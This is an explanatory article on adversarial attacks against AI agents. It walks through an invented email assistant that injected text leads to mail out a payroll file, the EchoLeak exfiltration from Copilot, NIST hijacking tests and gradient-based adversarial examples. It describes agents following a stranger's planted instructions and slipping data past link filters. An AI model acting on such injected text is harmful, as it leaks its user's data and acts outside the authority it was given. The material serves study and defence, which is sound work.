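# Adversarial attacks on the learned components of AI agents

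## Which parts of an AI agent are learned, and how can they be attacked?

An AI agent is a software system that takes in observations, chooses actions and carries them out over several steps. Most current agents pair a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, with ordinary software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file store or an email account. An attacker can attack the ordinary software or give the agent an input that makes the trained model behave wrongly while the code around it runs as written. Such an input could be a sentence, an altered image or a strange run of moves in a game.

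Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models, is older than today's agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006. In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The first attacks targeted a system that learned to recognise computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. A successful attack on such a system produced a wrong label. An agent uses its model's output to take actions such as sending a message or deleting a file, so a similar error can do more damage before anyone notices it.

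### The agent loop

An imaginary AI assistant works for the office manager of a small firm. It can read the manager's email, open files in the firm's document store, and send messages with files attached. It keeps notes from one day to the next and arranges meetings by messaging other firms' AI assistants. One morning the manager asks it to summarise the new email and answer anything simple.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens after such a request in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the email assistant would work in much the same way. Ordinary code first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the manager's request. The code converts this text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens. Converted back into text, these are either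 a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as "read message 14". The code runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again with the whole extended text. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

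The model only receives and produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions on the mailbox. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, including the parser that turns a raw email into readable text, the code that builds the prompt, the check that a tool call has the right format, and the login to the mail server. A learned component is any part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

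*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six parts of an agent: the language model, a planning module, memory, the tool layer, the interface to other agents and the runtime that holds them together. The planning module usually runs on the same trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the language model. Memory is partly learned, because ordinary code stores and fetches the assistant's notes, but a note's effect depends on the model once it is back in the prompt. Some agents also have a second model that screens incoming text or approves actions, and this guard is learned too. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can also fool such detectors, and that a detector may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

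Language models are only one kind of learned component. Others include the network that recognises road signs for a self-driving car and the network that picks moves in a game-playing program.

### Average and worst-case performance

Training fits a model to examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with the right answer. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from that answer, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A language model first learns to predict text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines machine learning as finding patterns or solving problems "without having to be explicitly programmed".

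The agent uses a learned model because nobody could write rules for answering every possible email. This also means that no document specifies what the model should do with each one. A programmer can check the mail parser against the published standard for email headers, but there is no such standard for responding to a message that seems to come from the manager's boss and asks for something slightly odd. The model's response follows from its weights, and people learn what it is mostly by testing the model. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the NCSC's data science research lead said that testing a system for weaknesses depends on understanding how it works, which is hard when the system derived its own logic from data.

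Developers usually judge a model by its average performance. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the right output and L for the loss. Average performance is then the expected loss over the inputs that normally turn up:

E[ L(f(x), y) ]

An attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution. If S(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker could put in place of x, the quantity that matters under attack is

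E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

which takes, for each ordinary input, the worst substitute within the attacker's reach. Adversarial robustness means doing well on this measure. For an image classifier S(x) might contain every picture that differs from x by an imperceptible amount. For the email assistant it contains every message a stranger could send, which is a much larger and vaguer set.

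The gap between the measures can be very large. Suppose the assistant mishandles one email in a million, and the manager receives 200 a day. Emails from honest senders would cause a failure about once in fourteen years. An attacker who finds one of the failing emails can send it immediately, both to the manager and to every other firm that uses the same assistant. Good average results therefore provide little assurance about inputs chosen by an attacker, and improving those results may not help. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust to adversarial attacks, while systems optimised for robustness may lose accuracy.

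The formula above treats the model as taking one input and giving one output. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026) notes that researchers have commonly defined robustness this way, for small changes to the input of a static model, and extends the idea to systems that act in a loop. This matters for the assistant because a wrong tool call at step three changes what the model reads at step four, so a single error can affect every later step.

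### Three routes to a learned component

An attacker can reach the model through what the agent observes, such as an email, a web page, a document or a camera image. Any input designed to make a learned component behave wrongly is an adversarial input. If an attacker hijacks the agent by placing adversarial text in material it reads, researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Attackers can also poison an agent, which means tampering with its training data or stored memory so that it misbehaves later. Poisoning can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A firm that builds its assistant on a model downloaded from a stranger runs this risk even if none of its incoming email is malicious.

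The remaining route is the behaviour of other agents. An opponent in a game can follow an adversarial policy, one trained to make the victim fail, and another firm's assistant can steer a negotiation over several messages. This route is listed separately because the attacker controls something that reacts to each of the victim's moves, though it could also go under the first heading, since everything the opponent does reaches the victim as an observation.

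An attack can also combine these routes. An email might lead the assistant to save a false note about a supplier's bank details, and the note might cause harm weeks later. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes an agent as a continuous loop of goals, reasoning, memory and tools, in which a compromise of one component can persist or spread through later rounds.

### Threat models and attack success rates

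An agent's security can only be judged against a specified attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, controls and wants. The NIST taxonomy follows the usual division of attackers' aims in computer security: to stop a system from working, to make it do something its owner did not intend, or to extract private information.

A white-box attack assumes full access to the model's internals, including its weights. A black-box attack assumes only that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial model, but researchers study the case because a defence that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. White-box attacks can also be a realistic threat to models whose internals are hidden,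 because attacks sometimes transfer, meaning that they succeed on a model other than the one they were developed against. The NCSC warns that an attacker who learns which public model a product derives from can prepare the attack on that model first.

For an agent, the most important question is often what the attacker controls. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a safer command line for agents, sets out a threat model that closely fits the email assistant. The attacker knows the agent's instructions, its tools and which model it uses, but cannot see or alter the traffic between the scaffold and the model. The attacker can tamper with some of the data that tools return, for example by sending messages that a search of the user's inbox then brings back. These powers are modest, and anyone who knows the manager's address has most of them.

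Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that a person or program judged successful. They argue that people often compare these rates when they should not. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, with the same threat model, the same standard of success and the same way of counting repeated tries. Otherwise, the comparison is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

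NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, illustrates how much these choices matter. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets planted instructions while performing a legitimate task. Against an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks the testers developed for that model reached 81%. On a separate set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts.

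The model is long out of date, so the numbers can't be used to estimate present risk, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. If the attack had a 57% chance of success on every task, repeated attempts would have raised the success rate to almost 100%. The rate rose only to 80%, which suggests that the attack hardly ever worked on some tasks.

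### Two attacks on the email assistant

Suppose an outsider wants the firm's payroll file. The outsider has no password and no access to the model, and can only send the manager an email.

In one version of the story, the mail parser copies an attachment's name into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. The outsider sends a message with an attachment name too long for the block, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. In the worst case, the computer then runs instructions that the outsider supplied, which copy the payroll file. The attack doesn't involve the model, which may not even have received the message. The bug is a conventional software flaw, like SQL injection, and would have been just as dangerous in an email program from the 1990s.

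In the other version, the parser has no bug. The outsider's email is correctly formatted, but its wording leads the model to treat a stranger's request as part of the job the manager assigned. The scaffold fetches the email and appends its text to the prompt, as it does with every email. The model then outputs a tool call to open the payroll file. The scaffold opens it because the assistant works with the manager's permissions, which cover that file. Next, the model outputs a call to email the file to an outside address. The call is valid and the account is allowed to send mail, so the scaffold sends the message and the mail server delivers it. The assistant finishes summarizing the morning's email and presents the summary to the manager.

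The example is invented, but it relies on a real mechanism. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same outcome, in which injected text makes a model inside an email program forward messages to an inbox the attacker controls. NIST expanded its tests to include sending all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, running untrusted programs and sending phishing emails, and it frequently got the agent to do each of these. A programmer checking the assistant's log in the example would find a correctly parsed email, two valid tool calls and no error message.

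## How do these attacks differ from conventional software vulnerabilities?

A programmer could fix the email assistant's faulty mail parser by adding a length check, but no comparable fix exists for the model that acted on a stranger's email. Comparing the model's flaw with SQL injection helps explain why. SQL injection also turns an attacker's data into a command, but programmers know how to prevent it completely.

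### SQL injection and its repair

SQL is the language that most programs use to query databases. Suppose the firm's website has a box in which customers look up their orders by surname, and the programmer builds the query by joining strings:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"`

If a customer types Smith, the database receives a request for the orders where the surname is 'Smith'. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If a customer types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command. That isn't valid SQL, so the query fails. An attacker ends the name early on purpose and continues with valid SQL, such as a condition that is true for every row. The database then returns everyone's orders. It parsed the text correctly, but the programmer made the mistake of sending the command and the customer's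 text as a single string.

A parameterised query keeps them apart. The program sends a template with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database first parses the template, which fixes the structure of the query. The program then supplies the surname, and the database compares it with the stored names without parsing it as SQL. O'Brien can now find his orders, and the attacker's text returns nothing unless it matches a customer's surname. The programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers will type, because the fix works for every possible string.

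*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, traces the history of SQL injection. The flaw is nearly 30 years old. It peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected them, and became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

### The same repair on a prompt

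A developer could try to treat the assistant's prompt the same way, using a template such as "Summarise this email for the manager" with a placeholder for the email. The scaffold can store the two parts separately, but a language model takes a single sequence of tokens, so the scaffold has to join them before the model runs. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C puts it, and there is no earlier parsing stage that fixes what the task is.

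Escaping, an older defence against SQL injection, fails too. It works in SQL because only a few characters, such as the quotation mark, have a special meaning, and a program can neutralise them. No particular character or word turns an English sentence into an instruction. A filter can block a well-known phrase, but an attacker can reword the request in any number of ways.

Developers can also mark where the email begins and ends. If they reserve special tokens for this purpose and strip those tokens from incoming mail, an outsider can't forge the boundary. Ordinary code can guarantee this, but not how the model will treat the text inside the boundary, which depends on training. David C reports that Microsoft found such marking makes injection harder, and recommends it for that purpose, but warns against products whose vendors promise to "stop" prompt injection.

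Complete separation would also prevent the assistant from doing part of its job. The manager asked it to answer anything simple, so it should send a brochure to a customer who asks for one. A stranger's text is supposed to influence which tool calls the model makes, whereas a surname should never influence the structure of a query. The developer wants the model to act on reasonable requests and ignore improper ones, and using a placeholder doesn't distinguish between them.

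### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection and compare it to an older problem, the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the customer named. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output replaced the billing records.

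Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used the customer's authority to write debugging output and the company's to write statistics, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved this, since the directory contained other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

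The email assistant is a deputy in the same position, because it holds the manager's permissions and reads requests from strangers. Capabilities worked for the compiler because its programmer knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, and could attach the right authority to each. The assistant's model generates each tool call from the whole prompt, with no reliable record of whose text led to the call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

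David C advises developers to assume that a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow, and to rely mainly on ordinary code to limit the agent's actions. David C also takes a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

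David C says only that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Current models have no internal boundary between instructions and data, so developers can't get the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query provides. This doesn't settle how rare training could make successful attacks, or whether a different kind of model could enforce the boundary.

### Comparing the two kinds of weakness

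| | Conventional flaw, such as SQL injection | Weakness of a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | An identifiable piece of code or configuration | The model's response to certain inputs, with no single faulty line |
| Specification | The code usually violates one | Usually none covers the input in question |
| Repair | A correct patch closes the flaw for every input | Retraining and filters make attacks fail more often |
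| Reliability | The attack usually works every time on an affected version | The attack may work on only some attempts |
| Transfer | The attack works wherever the same code runs | The attack may also work on separately trained models |
| Skill | Knowledge of programming and of the target system | Sometimes only clear writing, sometimes expertise in machine learning |

Some of these contrasts are less sharp in practice. Some conventional attacks depend on timing or memory layout and fail more often than they succeed. The attack on the model also breaks a rule, even though the model's response has no specification. Both attacks on the email assistant violate the firm's clear policy against sending payroll files to strangers, but a programmer can trace only the parser breach to code that departs from its specification.

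The skill needed to attack a model varies widely. Some attacks on image classifiers require the model's weights and a good deal of mathematics, but real attackers often manage with less. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake pages that steal passwords. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers to attacks optimised against a particular model. Recorded attacks on models may therefore be few partly because attackers have easier methods.

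### EchoLeak

Some attacks exploit both kinds of weakness. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found one they called EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how an outsider could obtain confidential data by sending a single email. The attack required no clicks and took effect when an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email.

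Two of the failures were in learned components. Microsoft had trained a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the email got past it because it read like normal business correspondence. Copilot's language model then followed the instructions in the email and put private data inside a web address in its answer.

The data left the company through gaps in ordinary software. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing them. The program that displayed the answer automatically contacted the link's address, and its list of trusted sites included a Microsoft service that could relay the request to the attacker. The scaffold had also put a stranger's email into the same prompt as internal files. Reddy and Gujral classify this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the access its task requires.

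The attack depended on every one of these failures, so Microsoft could stop it by fixing any one of them. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the details in June. The changes Reddy and Gujral describe are all in ordinary software. For example, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and customers can reportedly restrict its use of outside messages. These changes blocked that route for leaking data, but they did not give the model a reliable way to distinguish a stranger's instructions from its user's.

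Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, and call earlier attacks largely theoretical. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, regards it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Willison's description is more convincing because Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a real victim, so it was as much a demonstration as the earlier attacks were. Vendors have continued to find related weaknesses, and Pustozerova and colleagues list two from 2026, ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Reprompt.

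### CVE identifiers

EchoLeak has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns identifiers to publicly known flaws so that vendors and users know they are discussing the same one. A typical record names a product, the affected versions and the type of flaw. The EchoLeak record, in the copy published by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists no version numbers because Copilot is a hosted service that only Microsoft can update.

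Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both judged the attack easy to carry out remotely, with no action by the user. Microsoft also judged that the attack crossed from one security domain into another and could alter data to a limited extent, but the database's analysts accepted neither point. The rating depends partly on where one component's authority ends, which is hard to determine when a model combines outside email with internal files.

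A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, sorts flaws by type. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under the catalogue's general class for injection, although there is a more specific entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. That entry places the fault in how a product constructs its prompts. Its name implies that a developer could have neutralised the input, as with SQL, which is the assumption David C disputes. According to the entry's guidance, indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause and belong in another class. By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited the entry. At least one appears to be a filing error, since it concerns how an IBM operating system loads code libraries.

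A record that Amazon published in November 2026 deals with the overlap more directly. It describes a flaw in Kiro Web, an online programming tool, that let an attacker run commands in a customer's workspace if the agent repeated certain text back to the user. Amazon attributes the flaw to poor handling of that text "in combination with agents running specific models", including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next. It filed the flaw under both a conventional class and the class for prompts. Amazon could fix the text handling, but until it did, a customer's exposure depended partly on which model the agent ran.

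Security specialists disagree about whether a model should ever have a CVE identifier. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that an identifier should point to a distinct flaw that someone can fix, whereas a model that responds badly to an adversarial input is still performing its calculations as designed. Almost all models share this susceptibility, so a separate record for each would not give users useful information. The paper makes an exception for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because people can identify the poisoned file and replace it.

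NVIDIA supports this with an analogy to SQL injection, in which the fault lies with the application and the database works as designed. But databases offer parameterised queries, which let programmers keep commands and data apart, and language models have no equivalent. An application developer can limit what the agent can do, but can't make the model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions. Assigning every flaw to the application therefore makes its developer responsible for a weakness that only the model's developer can reduce at its source. NVIDIA also develops and distributes AI models, so it has an interest in where the responsibility falls.

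The CVE programme has leaned towards NVIDIA's position. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafted guidance on when AI flaws should receive identifiers and emphasised that most such flaws arise in applications, not models. Model developers are also joining the programme. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that since July 2026 Anthropic has been able to assign identifiers for flaws in its own software, services and open-source projects. That wording doesn't settle whether a weakness in a model's weights would count.

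### Incident reports

An incident report describes what happened to a particular system, unlike a CVE record, which describes a flaw. For conventional software, investigators can often explain an incident by naming the flaw and the version that contained it. But the email assistant's log would show two valid tool calls and no error. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, for which Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 specialists, finds that no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, and proposes what a report should contain.

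Investigators would need the full sequence of events, including everything the model read, the origin of each piece of outside data, all changes to memory and every tool call. They would also need to know whose identity the agent used for each call, and how much autonomy it had in practice as well as by design. Such records are large and sensitive. An attacker could target a company that has a duty to report, hoping the report will reveal its secrets.

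The European Union's AI Act only partly meets this need. Article 73 obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise doesn't trigger this duty unless it leads to harm. EchoLeak would fall outside it unless it had caused a kind of harm the Act lists. The Act also requires high-risk systems to produce logs, which their operators must keep for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs should cover tool calls or changes to memory. If an attacker planted a false note in an agent's memory and the note caused damage seven months later, the evidence of how it got there could already be gone.

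### The NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It excludes attacks on the surrounding platform, which conventional security catalogues cover. Its identifiers refer to types of attack, so one identifier can apply to thousands of products.

The taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI, such as language models. It groups attacks by whether the attacker aims to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. Generative AI has a further category, misuse, for attempts to get around restrictions on what a model will produce. Supply-chain attacks form a separate group for both kinds of AI. An attack type can appear under several aims. For example, indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) comes under availability, integrity and privacy because injected text can stall an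 agent, mislead its user or leak data.

Under NIST's taxonomy, EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection that compromised privacy. The taxonomy has no category for the incomplete link filter or the trusted service that relayed the request, so an organisation that used only this scheme would not record the parts of the attack that Microsoft could repair with certainty. The CVE record uses a single general class for injection, which doesn't separate the model's failures from the software's.

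### Is the difference only one of degree?

A security engineer might object that conventional security has always included problems that no patch fixes for good. Vendors update spam filters and antivirus programs indefinitely because attackers keep finding ways past them. Employees can also be tricked into misusing their access, as when a clerk sends the payroll file to someone posing as the boss. Firms have long managed that risk by restricting access and requiring a second signature.

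Many of these examples involve learned components. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against trained spam filters back to 2004. They also describe how researchers trained a model to imitate the security company Proofpoint's email protection, then used what they learned to get past the real system. Such cases show that the weakness is older than language models, but not that ordinary code shares it.

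Even a spam filter made entirely of hand-written rules can never be fully patched, because nobody can state exactly which messages are spam. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the task, and the email assistant has a similar task when it decides which requests are reasonable. Training adds a further difficulty, because learned components also fail where the right answer is obvious to a person. For example, an imperceptible change to a photograph can change a classifier's answer.

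An agent's model also has permission to act, whereas a message that gets past a spam filter reaches a person who may still ignore it. The clerk is a closer comparison, but an attacker can't practise on an exact copy of the clerk, as anyone can with a public model.

Conventional flaws are also harder to eliminate in practice than in principle. SQL injection remained common long after programmers knew how to prevent it, and a patch protects only those who install it. A firm with a well-trained model and old, unpatched software may be in more danger from the software than from the model.

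The remaining difference is how sure a developer can be that a repair works. A programmer who fixes the mail parser can show that no attachment name, however long, will overflow the block of memory, whereas a developer who retrains the assistant's model can show only that the attacks in a test now succeed less often. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences for learned components as empirical in this sense. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result doesn't establish how hard that prompt would be to find, so retraining can still make attacks more difficult. But the developer has to design the rest of the agent on the assumption that some will succeed.

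## Why do learned components fail on chosen inputs, and how are such inputs found?

Researchers disagree about why learned components fail on inputs an attacker chooses, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Image classifiers are easier to study than language models because an experimenter can alter a picture by a measured amount and check that it still looks the same to a person.

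### The discovery of adversarial examples

Early methods for getting past trained spam filters worked only on simple models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described a method for any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. They tried it on detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure and turned the counts into a score, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones.

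An attacker can't easily remove keywords from a malicious PDF without breaking it, but can add more. The researchers computed the gradient of the detector's score, which measures how fast the score changes with each keyword's count, and added the keywords that lowered the score most. Against a linear detector, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, five to ten additions were almost always enough. The attack worked nearly as well without access to the detector's internals, when the researchers trained a substitute on 100 files labeled by the real detector and designed the attack against the substitute.

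Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks that recognise photographs. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its valid range

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so the researchers approximated it with a standard optimisation procedure. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of slightly altered photographs as ostriches. The researchers called such images adversarial examples.

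On handwritten digits, changes chosen to cause errors reduced a network's accuracy to zero, though they averaged only about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet about half the answers remained correct, so random errors could not explain the result. Some adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy small "pockets" of the space of possible images, which random sampling rarely hits.

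### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. In their view networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and a linear model needs no hidden pockets to fail. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. Changing input i moves the score by wᵢ times the change, so the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total shift is

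ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to their number.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The shift is then 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, this shift raises a probability of 5% to about 95%.

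Random noise of the same size adds or subtracts ε without regard to the weights, so most of its effects cancel. Its typical effect on the score is ε × m × √n, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. Someone who tested this classifier with random noise would conclude that it was extremely stable.

The argument depends on the weights staying reasonably large as the number of inputs, n, grows. If the average weight shrank in proportion to 1/n, the shift would stay constant. The shift must also be large compared with the normal differences in score between images, and the calculation doesn't establish that for any real network.

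A deep network isn't linear, but its gradient gives the best linear approximation close to a particular image. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a change that people can see but that doesn't stop them from reading the digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Networks built from units that respond only near particular points, a much less linear design, still misclassified 55.4%, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. They also generalised poorly to new images.

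*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at boundaries, so the network is exactly linear within each region. If the account held exactly, an image and its adversarial version should share a region. They didn't, and the network bent more often along the attack direction than along a random one. This rules out the strictest version of the account, but a looser version could still be true, because a path with many slight bends can be close to straight. The frequent success of single-step gradient attacks strongly suggests that the slope at the original image helps predict the network's behaviour a little further away.

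### Patterns that people do not perceive

The linear account explains how tiny changes add up but not why a network would learn to respond to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature f is useful if

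E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robust if it stays useful after the attacker's worst permitted change δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they are robust.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and altered each training picture imperceptibly until a standard classifier gave it a randomly chosen label. They then changed the picture's label to match, so a cat might be labelled "dog", and to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

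In a stricter version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so all cat pictures received the same wrong label. The visible content of a picture now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7%. Only the adversarial changes connected the altered pictures to their new labels, so those changes must have contained real information about the categories.

The patterns may be more recognisable to people than this suggests. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that many networks produced for the same picture. Much of the noise cancelled out, leaving shapes that people could recognise, including a frog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful the patterns are, reasoning that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose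 representations from them alone.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common such examples are. They altered inputs to attack one network, then tested those inputs on four others of identical design trained from different random starting weights. If the inputs also changed the other networks' answers, the attack had probably altered a pattern in the data that all the networks had learned. If they had little effect, the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network's weights, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

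The share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that hardly affected the other networks depended on the size of the change. It was about 40% with a limit of 3/255 on each pixel value, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs were also fragile. When the researchers deliberately made adversarial examples that would not fool other networks, ordinary flipping, cropping, rotation and recolouring restored the right answer in about 86% of cases. The same treatment left 95% of ordinary adversarial examples with the attacker's label. Both causes are real, but on these small pictures an attacker allowed moderate changes relied almost entirely on patterns that the networks shared.

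### Accuracy against robustness

A model that stops using fragile but predictive patterns may lose accuracy. Suppose a classifier can use either one strong visible feature that is right 90% of the time or 10,000 faint ones. Each faint feature averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. One faint feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each faint feature by 0.06 toward the other class reverses that average, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature would still be right 90% of the time, but training for average performance would favor the faint ones.

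Crawford and colleagues found that an ordinary network classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 0.7% under attack with a limit of 8/255. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks as well as ordinary examples, lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.8% and raised accuracy under attack to 61.6%. When the attacker's limit doubled to 16/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.2%.

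Making a model more robust doesn't always make it less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues constructed data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a network's error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Any loss of accuracy depends on the task and on the size of the changes the model has to withstand.

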